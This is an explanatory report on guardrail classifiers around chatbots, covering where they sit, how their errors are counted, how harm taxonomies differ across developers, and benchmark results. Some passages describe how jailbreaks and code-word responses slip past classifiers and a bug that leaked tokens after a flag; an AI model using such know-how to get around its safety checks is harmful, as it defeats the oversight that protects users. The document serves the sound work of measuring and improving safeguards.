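# Measured error rates and policy mismatches of guardrail classifiers

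## What guardrail classifiers decide and how their errors are counted

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system as allowed or not allowed, so the system can act on the label. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers around the language model that writes the answers. The language model usually has its own safety training and refuses many harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. A classifier adds a second check, which the company can retrain or replace without changing the language model.

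A policy is a set of written rules for what a classifier should flag. Most policies divide harm into categories, such as violent crime or sexual content, and the list of categories with their definitions is called a harm taxonomy. A flag is the classifier's verdict that an item breaks the policy. Classifiers flag some harmless material and miss some harmful material. The rates of these two errors are hard to state, partly because of arithmetic and partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful.

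Six families of classifier recur in the published measurements:

- Llama Guard is Meta's series of guard models (language models that a developer turns into classifiers and releases for others to run), and the version that Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes reads both text and images.
- ShieldGemma is Google's series of guard models, built on its Gemma language models.
- Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced, has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe.
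- gpt-oss-safeguard, the subject of OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), takes the policy as part of its input, so whoever runs it can write the rules.
- Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's guards for its Claude models, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content.
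- Moderation endpoints, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, are online services that return labels or scores for whatever content a customer submits.

### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can read the prompt before the main model answers, the finished response before the user sees it, or both. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts guardrails by this timing and by how much text each verdict is based on: a token (a word or piece of a word), a whole prompt or response, or the entire session history.

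Whether a classifier filters prompts or responses affects which mistakes it can make. Suppose someone asks how to hurt themselves and the main model replies with sympathy and a helpline number. A prompt filter would have blocked the exchange, while a response filter would find nothing to flag. According to Meta's card for Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, filtering prompts stops unsafe content earliest, while filtering responses gives the main model a chance to answer a bad prompt well. In some of Meta's internal tests, prompt filtering reduced safety violations more than response filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

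A response often makes no sense without its prompt. For example, "Yes, the second one works better" could refer to a paint or a poison. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* therefore prescribes two templates for Llama Guard 4, one for judging a user's message, which must leave out the reply, and one for judging a reply, which must include the user's message as context. In both cases the verdict covers only the last message. Attackers can exploit a classifier that reads only responses by getting the main model to write in code words or metaphors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's first paper, counters this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with its prompt.

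The classifier can also check a response while the main model is still writing it. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues estimates after every token how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system cuts the response off once this score passes a threshold. The classifier has to score each opening without seeing the rest of the text. Two responses can share a harmless opening even if only one later becomes dangerous, so the opening should get a low score in both. The Qwen Team built whole-text and token-by-token versions of the same guard, and the token-by-token version scored about two points lower on average in benchmark tests. On 813 responses in which annotators had marked the earliest problematic sentence, the token-by-token version raised its first flag within that sentence nearly 86% of the time.

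### What follows a flag

A classifier's label has an effect only when other software acts on it. OpenAI lets developers decide "how, if at all" to use gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts.

The bluntest action is refusal, where the system replaces the answer with a stock apology. If the response is already appearing on the user's screen, the system can stop it midway. It can also use fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model so that the user still gets an answer. In other cases, the system may only log the exchange or send it to a human reviewer, without the user noticing.

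Often a flag only triggers another classifier. In the two-stage design of Cunningham and colleagues, a lightweight model screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate model that uses more compute. The first model can therefore flag a lot of harmless material while users see very few refusals. In one version, it passed on around 10% of all traffic. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in the relevant domain and a slower reasoning model to review it. In some circumstances the reasoning model runs after the user has received the response, and OpenAI can still intervene at that point.

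The effect of an error rate depends on what a flag triggers. A 10% rate of mistaken flags would ruin a chatbot that refuses on every flag, but in a first-stage screen it would only add some computing time. The triggered action can also fail when the classifier is right. During a bug-bounty programme in which Anthropic paid invited participants to look for jailbreaks, Sharma and colleagues found that a bug had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

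### The measures

Suppose someone has labelled every item in a collection as harmful or harmless under some policy. Comparing those labels with the classifier's flags sorts the items into four groups. The numbers below are for a hypothetical service that handles a million messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
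| Harmless | 9,990 false positives (FP) | 989,010 true negatives (TN) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share that it misses:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful:

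$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Many papers report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It leaves out true negatives, so readers cannot calculate the false-positive rate from F1 alone.

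These measures all describe a classifier at one threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives the precision-recall curve. The area under that curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect classifier and about equal to the share of harmful items in the test for one that scores items at random.

Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for an older guard model, reports three of these measures. On an internal English test, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939, an AUPRC of 0.985 and a false-positive rate of 4.0%, compared with 0.877, 0.927 and 8.1% for its predecessor, Llama Guard 2. The page also gives an F1 and a false-positive rate for GPT-4 used as a classifier, but no AUPRC, presumably because a precision-recall curve needs a score for every item and GPT-4 produced only verdicts.

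Wang and colleagues define a "pass guardrail rate" as the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail lets through, which is its false-negative rate on attacks alone. Their "attack success rate" counts only the attempts that also get the main model to produce something harmful. The main model may refuse an attack that the classifier missed, so a classifier's false-negative rate tends to overstate how often the whole system fails.

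### Base rates

The classifier in the table has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, but its precision is about 8% because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. It flags 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones (1% of 999,000), so 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct.

Now run the same classifier on a balanced test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. It flags 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, and precision is 98.9%. The classifier has not changed at all. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful items, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

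$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

and precision falls towards zero as $\pi$ does. F1 goes the same way, from 0.94 on the balanced set to 0.15 on the million messages. For half of the flags on live traffic to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, eleven times lower than the 1% that looked so good on the balanced set. Benchmarks commonly contain a large share of harmful items, because a test with one harmful item in a thousand would need an enormous number of labels to measure recall. Their precision and F1 figures therefore do not carry over to live traffic.

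The false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common harmful items are, because it is calculated only from harmless ones, but it does depend on which harmless items are tested. In Meta's in-house English test, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11%, according to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces. With those figures, precision in the million-message example drops to 0.6%, with nearly 110,000 false flags. This almost certainly overstates the errors on ordinary chatbot traffic. Meta averaged its results over samples from its hazard categories, so the harmless items were probably close to violating the policy, whereas ordinary traffic is full of requests for things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Conversely, a rate measured on ordinary traffic understates the errors for people whose legitimate work is close to a restricted subject. When Sharma and colleagues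 added classifiers against chemical weapons, false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### Flag rates

A company watching its live traffic does not know which messages are truly harmful. What it can count is flags. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, harmful and harmless together:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

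In the example, the flag rate is 1.089%, close to the false-positive rate of 1% because harmful messages are rare. On another service, where 12,100 of a million messages are harmful, a classifier with the same 90% recall that never flags a harmless message would also produce 10,890 flags, giving the same flag rate with a false-positive rate of zero.

Anthropic's two papers do not consistently distinguish the flag rate from the false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues report that a prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic and call that figure a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, defined as the proportion of queries refused, but elsewhere describe the improvement as one in the false-positive rate. The distinction matters little at 44%, since the false-positive rate would still have exceeded 43% even if 1% of the traffic had been truly dangerous.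 It could matter at 0.05%. If 250 of the 500 flags per million queries were real attempts to get weapons information, the false-positive rate would be about half the flag rate. The false-positive rate can never exceed the flag rate divided by the harmless share of traffic. The flag rate does not measure recall, so a classifier that flags very little may be precise or may be missing nearly all harmful queries.

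The main model also refuses some requests itself. Over-refusal means that the system as a whole refuses harmless requests, whichever part caused the refusal. To isolate the classifiers' share, Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with the classifiers on against refusals by the unguarded model.

### Messages, conversations and sessions

Error rates also depend on what counts as one item. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and a conversation contains ten of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in the conversation would be

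$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

Real errors are not independent. A pharmacology student who draws one false flag will probably draw several, so the same number of errors is spread over fewer conversations. The rate per message therefore does not determine the rate per conversation, which could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The gap between the two rates is wider for long sessions. An automated coding session that makes 200 calls to the model, with a false-positive rate of 0.05% per call, would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent.

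Recall is also higher per conversation than per message if catching one harmful message counts as catching the conversation, because a harmful conversation usually contains several.

Token-by-token classifiers have the same problem inside a single response. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on streaming guards, follows the usual convention of counting an example as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. A long response then has hundreds of chances to produce a stray high score, so developers smooth the scores. The Qwen Team counts a response as flagged only if two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in deployment. The convention can also overstate how well a guard blocks attacks, because a flag can come after the reader has already received the harmful instructions. Cunningham and colleagues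 treat an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any moment, and they note that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

Published comparisons mix these units. Sharma and colleagues measured the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues report a share of queries and place it directly beside the earlier figure. Going by the papers' wording, the two figures have different denominators.

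### Errors and policy mismatches

Every measure so far depends on knowing which items are harmful. Whoever decides that is applying a policy, which may differ from the classifier's.

Llama Guard 4's specialised advice category covers responses that contain specialised medical advice. If a hospital used the classifier to guard an assistant for nurses, it might flag a correct answer about a drug dose. The flag would be right under Meta's policy but useless to the hospital. This is a policy mismatch, because the classifier correctly applied a policy that differs from the hospital's. Flagging a question about visiting hours as a weapons offence would be an error, because the classifier would have failed to apply its own policy.

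Better training data or a larger model can reduce errors, but neither fixes a policy mismatch, which requires changing the rules or choosing another guard. Llama Guard 4 accepts rewritten category descriptions in its prompt, and gpt-oss-safeguard expects the whole policy there. An ordinary classifier's "own policy" is somewhat unclear because, as OpenAI points out, the classifier never sees the written policy during training and has to infer it from labelled examples. Where the labellers departed from the written policy, the classifier learned to do the same.

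A benchmark score combines errors with policy mismatches. The Qwen Team scored the same verdicts from its 8-billion-parameter whole-text guard twice on two public sets of prompts, counting "controversial" first as unsafe and then as safe. F1 fell from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, which has strict labels, and rose from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive ones. Some of the swing may come from the different share of harmful items in the two sets, since F1 is sensitive to that. Still, a reader who saw only the strict score on OpenAI's set would conclude that the guard was mediocre, when a large part of the gap came from disagreement about borderline prompts. Meta left rival guards out of its own comparison because they typically follow other policies, according to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces.

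Even a developer's own benchmark can stop matching its current policy. OpenAI had to adapt one of its internal policies to test gpt-oss-safeguard on the moderation data it had released in 2022, because its rules had changed since then.

An in-house test set labelled under the classifier's own policy avoids policy mismatches, but the same company then writes the rules, labels the items and builds the classifier. Outside labels are independent but usually follow a different policy. To distinguish classifier errors from policy mismatches, each item needs two labels, one under the classifier's written policy and one under the policy of whoever wants to use it. A flag is an error if it contradicts the classifier's policy, and a mismatch if it agrees with that policy but contradicts the user's.

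## What the written policies count as harm

Most developers of guardrail classifiers publish their policy, or at least a list of categories with a sentence or two on each. The lists differ a lot. Meta's policy forbids medical advice and Alibaba's forbids help with cheating at school, while Google and OpenAI have no rule on either.

### The published taxonomies

Meta built Llama Guard 3 and 4 on a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and added a fourteenth category for attempts to misuse the tool a chatbot uses to run code. The smallest model in the series has only the original 13, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. According to Meta's model card for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, each guard follows its own policy and should do better on tests based on that policy. Meta adopted the MLCommons list hoping it would become an industry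 standard, but the other developers compared here use different lists.

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines six harm types for Google's guard, and Google trained the guard on all six. But Google's *Model Page* gives developers rules for only four: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information. It leaves out violence and profanity.

OpenAI's guide to its moderation endpoint lists 13 categories, compared with Meta's 14, but they cover only six subjects: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other seven are subcategories, such as "hate/threatening". The same list appears in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

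Alibaba's guard has the longest list, with 28 categories under nine headings. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper from the company's AAIG group, adopts this taxonomy from S-Eval, an earlier safety benchmark. Ant Group's guard, described in *SingGuard* (2026), has 27 categories under eight headings, one of them for politically sensitive content and another for benign content.

*llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes a 23-category guard that NVIDIA tuned to its own risk taxonomy. Zeng and colleagues cite WildGuard, which other developers often use for comparison, as an example of guards that lack either a breakdown by harm type or a probability score. A company can ignore flags in a category it doesn't care about only if the guard reports which category each flag belongs to.

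In the table below, "none" means that no category names the topic, although a broader category may still catch some cases.

| Topic | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | OpenAI's endpoint | YuFeng-XGuard (S-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | None | Only in the six-type policy | None | Profane or insulting language that attacks people |
| Defamation | False claims likely to injure a living person's reputation | None | None | False information meant to harm a person, group or organisation |
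| Intellectual property | Anything that may violate someone's rights | None | None | None, apart from trade secrets and cracked software protection |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Any specialised advice | None | None | Unqualified, unlicensed or high-risk advice |
| Elections | False information about how elections work | None | None | None |
| Political unrest | None | None | None | Incitement to riots or illegal assemblies; radical calls to overthrow the established system |
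| Adult sexual content | Erotica | Any reference to sexual acts, except in sex education | Content meant to arouse or to promote sexual services, except sex education | Obscene or illegal sexual material |
| Personal information | Sensitive, nonpublic details that could undermine someone's security | None | None | Attempts to obtain, expose or misuse it |
| Depictions of violence | None | Only in the six-type policy, if gratuitous | Any depiction of death, violence or injury | None, apart from the abuse of children |
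| Cheating at school | None | None | None | Content that promotes it |

### Where the policies part

Policies differ on whether profanity must be aimed at people to count as harm. The six-type policy of Zeng and colleagues treats vulgar language as a violation in itself, so a user who swears at a broken printer would break the rule. S-Eval covers swearing only when someone uses it to attack or degrade people.

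Two of the policies have a category for defamation. Meta's definition protects only living people and doesn't mention intent. S-Eval's also protects groups and organisations, but requires intent to harm the target's reputation. Someone who spreads a false rumour to harm a restaurant chain's reputation therefore violates S-Eval's defamation rule but not Meta's.

Whether a text violates Meta's rules on defamation, elections or intellectual property depends on facts outside the text. For example, "The polls close at eight" is a violation only where they close at a different time. Meta acknowledges that judging these categories fully may require up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems for services where these categories matter a lot. Missing a false statement about voting hours is an error under Meta's policy, but even a careful reader would miss it without knowing the hours.

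Meta's rule on professional advice is the strictest, because it covers all specialised financial, medical or legal advice, good or bad. S-Eval's medical rule covers diagnoses and treatment plans offered "without professional qualifications, potentially endangering health". A chatbot has no professional qualifications, so the rule might apply to every diagnosis it gives, though it might also apply only to the dangerous ones.

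The two Chinese taxonomies differ most visibly from the American ones on political content. SingGuard has a heading for it. S-Eval does not, but its rules on extremism cover illegal assemblies and radical ideologies that call for the overthrow of established systems. Of the four developers in the table, only Meta has a rule on elections, which covers false information about procedures, such as the time or place of voting. A false claim about a candidate would instead fall under defamation.

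For adult sexual content, Google's text policy is the broadest because it counts any reference to a sexual act. OpenAI considers the purpose of the text, so a clinical or matter-of-fact description should pass. Google and OpenAI both explicitly exempt sex education. Meta's one-line definition has no exemptions and probably needs none, since few people would consider educational material erotica.

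The policies also differ on whether content breaks a rule by mentioning a harm or only by helping with it. Most of Meta's crime categories cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the crime. A news report on how police caught a fraud ring does none of these. OpenAI's category for illicit acts requires advice or instructions, but its violence category requires only a depiction. In OpenAI's sample output, a still from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. OpenAI also warns that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

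S-Eval is inconsistent about whether discussing a crime counts as harm. Its property crime rule covers encouragement and methods, but its drug rule covers "discussion related to" manufacturing, trafficking or abuse. Read literally, the drug rule would forbid a sociology lecture on the drug trade. Alibaba's team probably didn't intend this, since it trained the guard on safe, constructive answers to reduce over-blocking.

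Training examples can clarify a vague written definition of harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard for Russian and English whose developers paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject where they could. Their Russian test sets, for example, pair prompts about drugs with prompts about pharmacology, and prompts promoting fascism with prompts about its history. The pairs let the developers measure false positives and false negatives within one topic.

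### Categories with the same name

Meta, Google and OpenAI all forbid hate, but they protect different groups. Google's list is open. It includes age and veteran status and ends with "any other protected status". Meta's list is closed and includes serious disease but not age or veteran status. OpenAI's list is also closed and omits all three, but OpenAI treats hateful content aimed at other groups as harassment and gives chess players as an example. An insult against old people is therefore hate under Google's policy, harassment under OpenAI's and no violation under the policy on Meta's model card.

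Overlapping categories can produce errors when each category is scored separately, even if the overall verdict is correct. When Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on their own data, it also labelled 76% of the hate speech as harassment. If an item is labelled only as hate in the data, the harassment label counts as a false positive in category-by-category scoring. The same answer counts as correct if the test scores only whether the item was judged unsafe.

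One developer may also publish two versions of the same rule, as Meta does on its model card and in the text it gives developers to paste into the guard's prompt. On the model card, Meta defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of a protected characteristic. In the prompt text, Meta also forbids content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", without saying about whom. The prompt text also widens the sexual category from erotica to include nude adults, and omits the part of the specialised advice rule that covers claims that dangerous activities are safe.

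Google's page has a similar discrepancy. Its sample prompt has a short rule on hate that omits age, veteran status and gender identity, which the full guideline includes. Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how the rule is phrased, so a developer who copies the sample may get different verdicts from one who copies the guideline.

#### Severity

A category name does not show how serious a violation must be. OpenAI uses subcategories for severity, so a violent image can count as "violence" alone or as both "violence" and "violence/graphic". Meta has one severity level per category, and Qwen3Guard labels borderline material "controversial".

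The score that OpenAI's classifier returns for each category represents the model's confidence that the content belongs there, not how severe the content is. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than an ambiguous threat of murder, so a company cannot reliably allow mild insults by raising the threshold.

#### Prompts, responses and images

Google writes two versions of each rule. A prompt must not "contain or seek generation of" the forbidden content, and a chatbot must not generate it. A request for a racist joke breaks the prompt rule even if the request itself contains nothing racist.

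Every definition on Meta's model card for Llama Guard begins with "Responses that", although the model also classifies prompts. A question about a medicine contains no medical advice, so readers can't tell from the definition alone whether the question is a violation. Presumably a prompt breaks the rule if it asks for a forbidden response, but Meta doesn't say so.

OpenAI uses the same definitions for prompts and responses, but one category, "self-harm/intent", mostly concerns users. It covers people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, so it could flag someone who writes that she has an eating disorder and wants to recover. Meta's self-harm category covers only content that enables, encourages or endorses self-harm. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, so a service could respond to this flag by showing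 a helpline.

Rules for text may not apply to images. Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories, including both hate categories, work only on text, and the endpoint gives an image without text a score of 0 in each. A hateful picture without text would get the lowest possible hate score without being assessed for hate. Google wrote separate rules for its image guard, ShieldGemma 2. In Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, an image breaks the rule on sexual content only if it shows explicit or graphic acts, while a sexual reference is enough to break the text rule.

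### Four mild requests under four policies

The policies differ on ordinary requests as well as extreme ones. The verdicts below come from reading the written policies, not from testing the classifiers. Each verdict is for a reply that does what the user asked, and the ShieldGemma column uses Google's four published rules.

| Request | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | OpenAI's endpoint | YuFeng-XGuard (S-Eval) |
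|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?" | Flag: specialised advice | Allow | Allow | Unclear |
| "Write an insult for old people who hold up the checkout queue." | Allow by the model card; flag by the text for developers | Flag: hate speech | Flag: harassment | Flag: abusive language |
| "What was the first day of the Battle of the Somme like for the soldiers?" | Allow | Allow | Flag: violence | Allow |
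| "Write a scene in which a couple spend the night together, nothing explicit." | Allow | Flag: sexually explicit | Allow | Allow |

A helpful answer to the painkiller question contains specialised medical advice, so Meta's rule applies even if the answer is correct. Under S-Eval, the verdict depends on whether a general answer about two common drugs counts as a treatment plan and whether it might endanger anyone's health.

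The insult belittles people because of their age, and Google's rule on hate lists age. Meta's model card does not, but the text for developers forbids negative stereotypes about anyone, and the insult uses one by saying that people of this age are slow at the checkout. S-Eval forbids insulting language that degrades groups, whether or not the group has special protection.

An accurate account of the Battle of the Somme depicts death and injury, which is all that OpenAI's violence category requires. The six-type policy for ShieldGemma would allow the account because it exempts violence with historical context. A question about the battle doesn't depict death or injury, so under OpenAI's definitions a prompt filter should pass the question and a response filter should flag the answer.

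A love scene violates Google's rule if it refers to sex at all. OpenAI's rule allows it if the writer doesn't intend to arouse the reader, and Meta's rule allows it if it isn't erotica.

### The arithmetic of mismatch

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 items labeled unsafe, and 300 of them belong to a category that the guard's policy omits, such as defamation. The guard catches 630 of the other 700 (90%) and none of the 300, so its measured recall is 63%. Of the 37 percentage points it misses, 30 come from the omitted category and 7 from classification errors.

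More generally, let $m$ be the share of the benchmark's unsafe items that the guard's policy omits, $r$ the guard's recall on the items its policy covers, and $q$ the share of omitted items that it flags anyway. Then

$$\text{measured recall} = (1-m)\,r + m\,q$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $q = 0$, a guard that followed its policy perfectly would score 70%. A less accurate guard with a broader policy could score higher. For example, one that covers every category in the benchmark but misses a quarter of the items in each would score 75%.

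The guard's errors can also raise its measured recall. If it flags 60 of the 300 omitted items, recall rises to 69%, even though those 60 flags are false positives under its own policy.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a guard's policy forbids content that the benchmark labels safe. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 safe items, and 100 of them contain medical advice, which the guard's policy forbids. The guard flags 90 of these 100 and 18 of the other 900. Its measured false-positive rate is 10.8%, of which 9 percentage points come from the policy difference and 1.8 from errors. The guard also missed 10 items that it should have flagged under its own policy, but the benchmark counts these misses as correct.

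Combining the two halves gives 2,000 verdicts, which can be scored under either policy:

| Measure | Benchmark's labels | Guard's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 1,000 | 800 |
| Recall | 63% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10.8% | 1.5% |
| Precision | 85.4% | 97.6% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Under its own policy, the guard should flag the 700 covered items and the 100 items of medical advice, and it flags 720 of these 800. The 300 items in the omitted category count as harmless. The guard's verdicts are the same in both columns, but its F1 score is mediocre in one and good in the other.

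A broader policy also tends to produce more flags. Zeng and colleagues turn ShieldGemma's separate harm scores into one verdict by taking the highest. If the threshold stays fixed, adding a category to such a guard can add flags but not remove them. The additional flags count as false positives on a benchmark with a narrow policy.

Some guards allow a fairer comparison because they accept a different policy. When Zeng and colleagues tested ShieldGemma on OpenAI's moderation data, they replaced Google's definitions with OpenAI's original ones. On ToxicChat, another public benchmark, they kept their own six harm types because they judged that these cover different aspects of the benchmark's idea of toxicity. The ToxicChat result may therefore reflect more policy mismatch than the OpenAI result. A guard with a fixed policy can instead be tested only on the categories it covers, but this requires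 a benchmark with category labels.

### From the written policy to the trained classifier

No one can tell from a written policy whether a trained classifier follows it. A developer can write a careful rule on profanity and then train the classifier on very few profane examples. In the 4,500-item test set from Zeng and colleagues, raters marked only 40 items as obscene and 70 as violent, compared with 895 as hate speech. Zeng and colleagues reported no separate results for obscenity or violence.

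The labels may also depart from the rule. Zeng and colleagues had three people rate each item and took the majority verdict. Alibaba's team used one large language model to label its training data and another to check the labels. The data came from many public sources, and relabelling it under S-Eval changed some labels from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe. The team reports removing some of these contradictory items, about 10% of the data. The reversals show that the public sources followed different standards, although some may be mistakes by the labelling models.

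A guard may fail to apply its policy even when it is given that policy at the moment of judgment. According to *SingGuard*, guards often learn to link surface features of a text to a fixed label, and then don't respond to new rules in their prompt. Ant Group's team tried to prevent this by training its guard on the same text under different rules, with the label changed to match. A harm that the current rules don't mention may therefore count as safe. In the team's own test with changing rules, the guard's verdicts matched the supplied rules 74% of the time in its slowest and most deliberate mode, compared with 65% for a general-purpose model of similar type.

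## Benchmark tests of guard models

The developer of a guard model usually tests it first, on items labelled under the developer's own policy. The same model can score far better or far worse when outsiders test it on public datasets.

### Developers' own figures

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on responses that Meta had labelled under its own policy. The model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, covers four such tests and lists the changes in scores from Llama Guard 3, so readers can calculate the older models' scores too.

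| Meta's in-house test | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 of Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | 53% |
| Text in other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 51% |
| Prompts with one image | 41% | 9% | 38% | 30% |
| Prompts with several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | 35% |

In English, the guard's recall of 69% and F1 of 61% imply a precision of about 55%, so nearly half of its flags were wrong even according to Meta's own labels. The precision figure is approximate because Meta averages over its harm categories. In other languages, the guard flags a smaller share of both harmful and harmless content.

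When Meta released the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in 2024, it reported an F1 of 93.9% and a false-positive rate of 4.0%. On Meta's newer English test, the same model has an F1 of 53% and a false-positive rate of 14%. Both tests were in-house, in English and under Meta's policy. Since the model was the same, the tests must differ. Meta presumably chose harder items for the newer test or gave rare categories more weight.

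The image model shows a similar drop. Microsoft's catalogue page for another 2024 model, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, lists F1 scores by category from 0.698 for child exploitation to 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons, compared with the 30% and 35% in the table. The page also reports that the model did worse on prompts than on responses, because a question like "how do I buy this" depends entirely on the accompanying image. Comparing these 2024 scores with a 2026 result would be misleading.

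Google tested ShieldGemma in 2024, partly on its own data under its own six harm types and partly on public sets. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's paper on its own guard model, lists F1 scores for the largest ShieldGemma of 80.5 on OpenAI's moderation data and 54.3 on WildGuardTest, a set of ordinary and adversarial prompts from the Allen Institute for AI.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard differently, giving the model several internal policies at once and comparing its verdicts with OpenAI's own labels. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller one. OpenAI's unreleased internal classifier reached 52.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, reached 32.5%.

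The 46.3% accuracy figure comes from an unusually strict scoring method. According to Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, an item counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy provided. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would be right on all five only about 47% of the time. The figure is useful for comparing models on OpenAI's test, but it can't be converted into a recall or a false-positive rate.

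### Fourteen guards on four public datasets

The largest recent comparison of open guards comes from Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They ran 14 guards on 79,331 prompts, of which 43,393 counted as harmful. The prompts came from four sources:

- HarmBench (103 prompts) and StrongREJECT (154) are lists of requests that a chatbot should refuse.
- BeaverTails supplied 11,553 items that human annotators had marked as harmful.
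- RealToxicityPrompts supplied 67,521 snippets of naturally occurring text, 31,583 of them harmful, and all 35,938 harmless items in the benchmark.

Harsh and colleagues kept only material on eight kinds of harm, including violence, harassment, profanity and health misinformation. They discarded the prompts about copyright and cybercrime.

The paper ranks the guards by recall and also gives precision. The false-positive rate $f$ follows from recall $r$, precision $p$ and the two totals:

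$$f = r \cdot \frac{43{,}393}{35{,}938}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
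| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4 billion | 46.8% | 89.1% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

A chart of confusion matrices in the same paper implies different rates for most of these guards, such as 27% for Llama Guard 4. The chart is probably wrong, because the paper's tables agree with one another.

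Harsh and colleagues conclude that Qwen3Guard is the best of the 14 models tested and that several popular guards are dangerously conservative, since gpt-oss-safeguard misses 75% of the harmful material. Qwen3Guard ranks first in recall only if its middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe. If the label counts as safe, the guard falls to tenth, but it still catches almost twice as much harmful material as gpt-oss-safeguard at the same false-positive rate.

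Nearly three quarters of the harmful items come from RealToxicityPrompts and were labeled by Perspective, Google's automatic scorer of toxic language, rather than by people. An item counts as harmful if it scores above 0.5 on any of seven kinds of toxicity. Each score is an average of the scores for the prompt and the text that originally followed it. Harsh and colleagues say that they tested guards only on prompts, so some labels may partly reflect text that the guards never saw.

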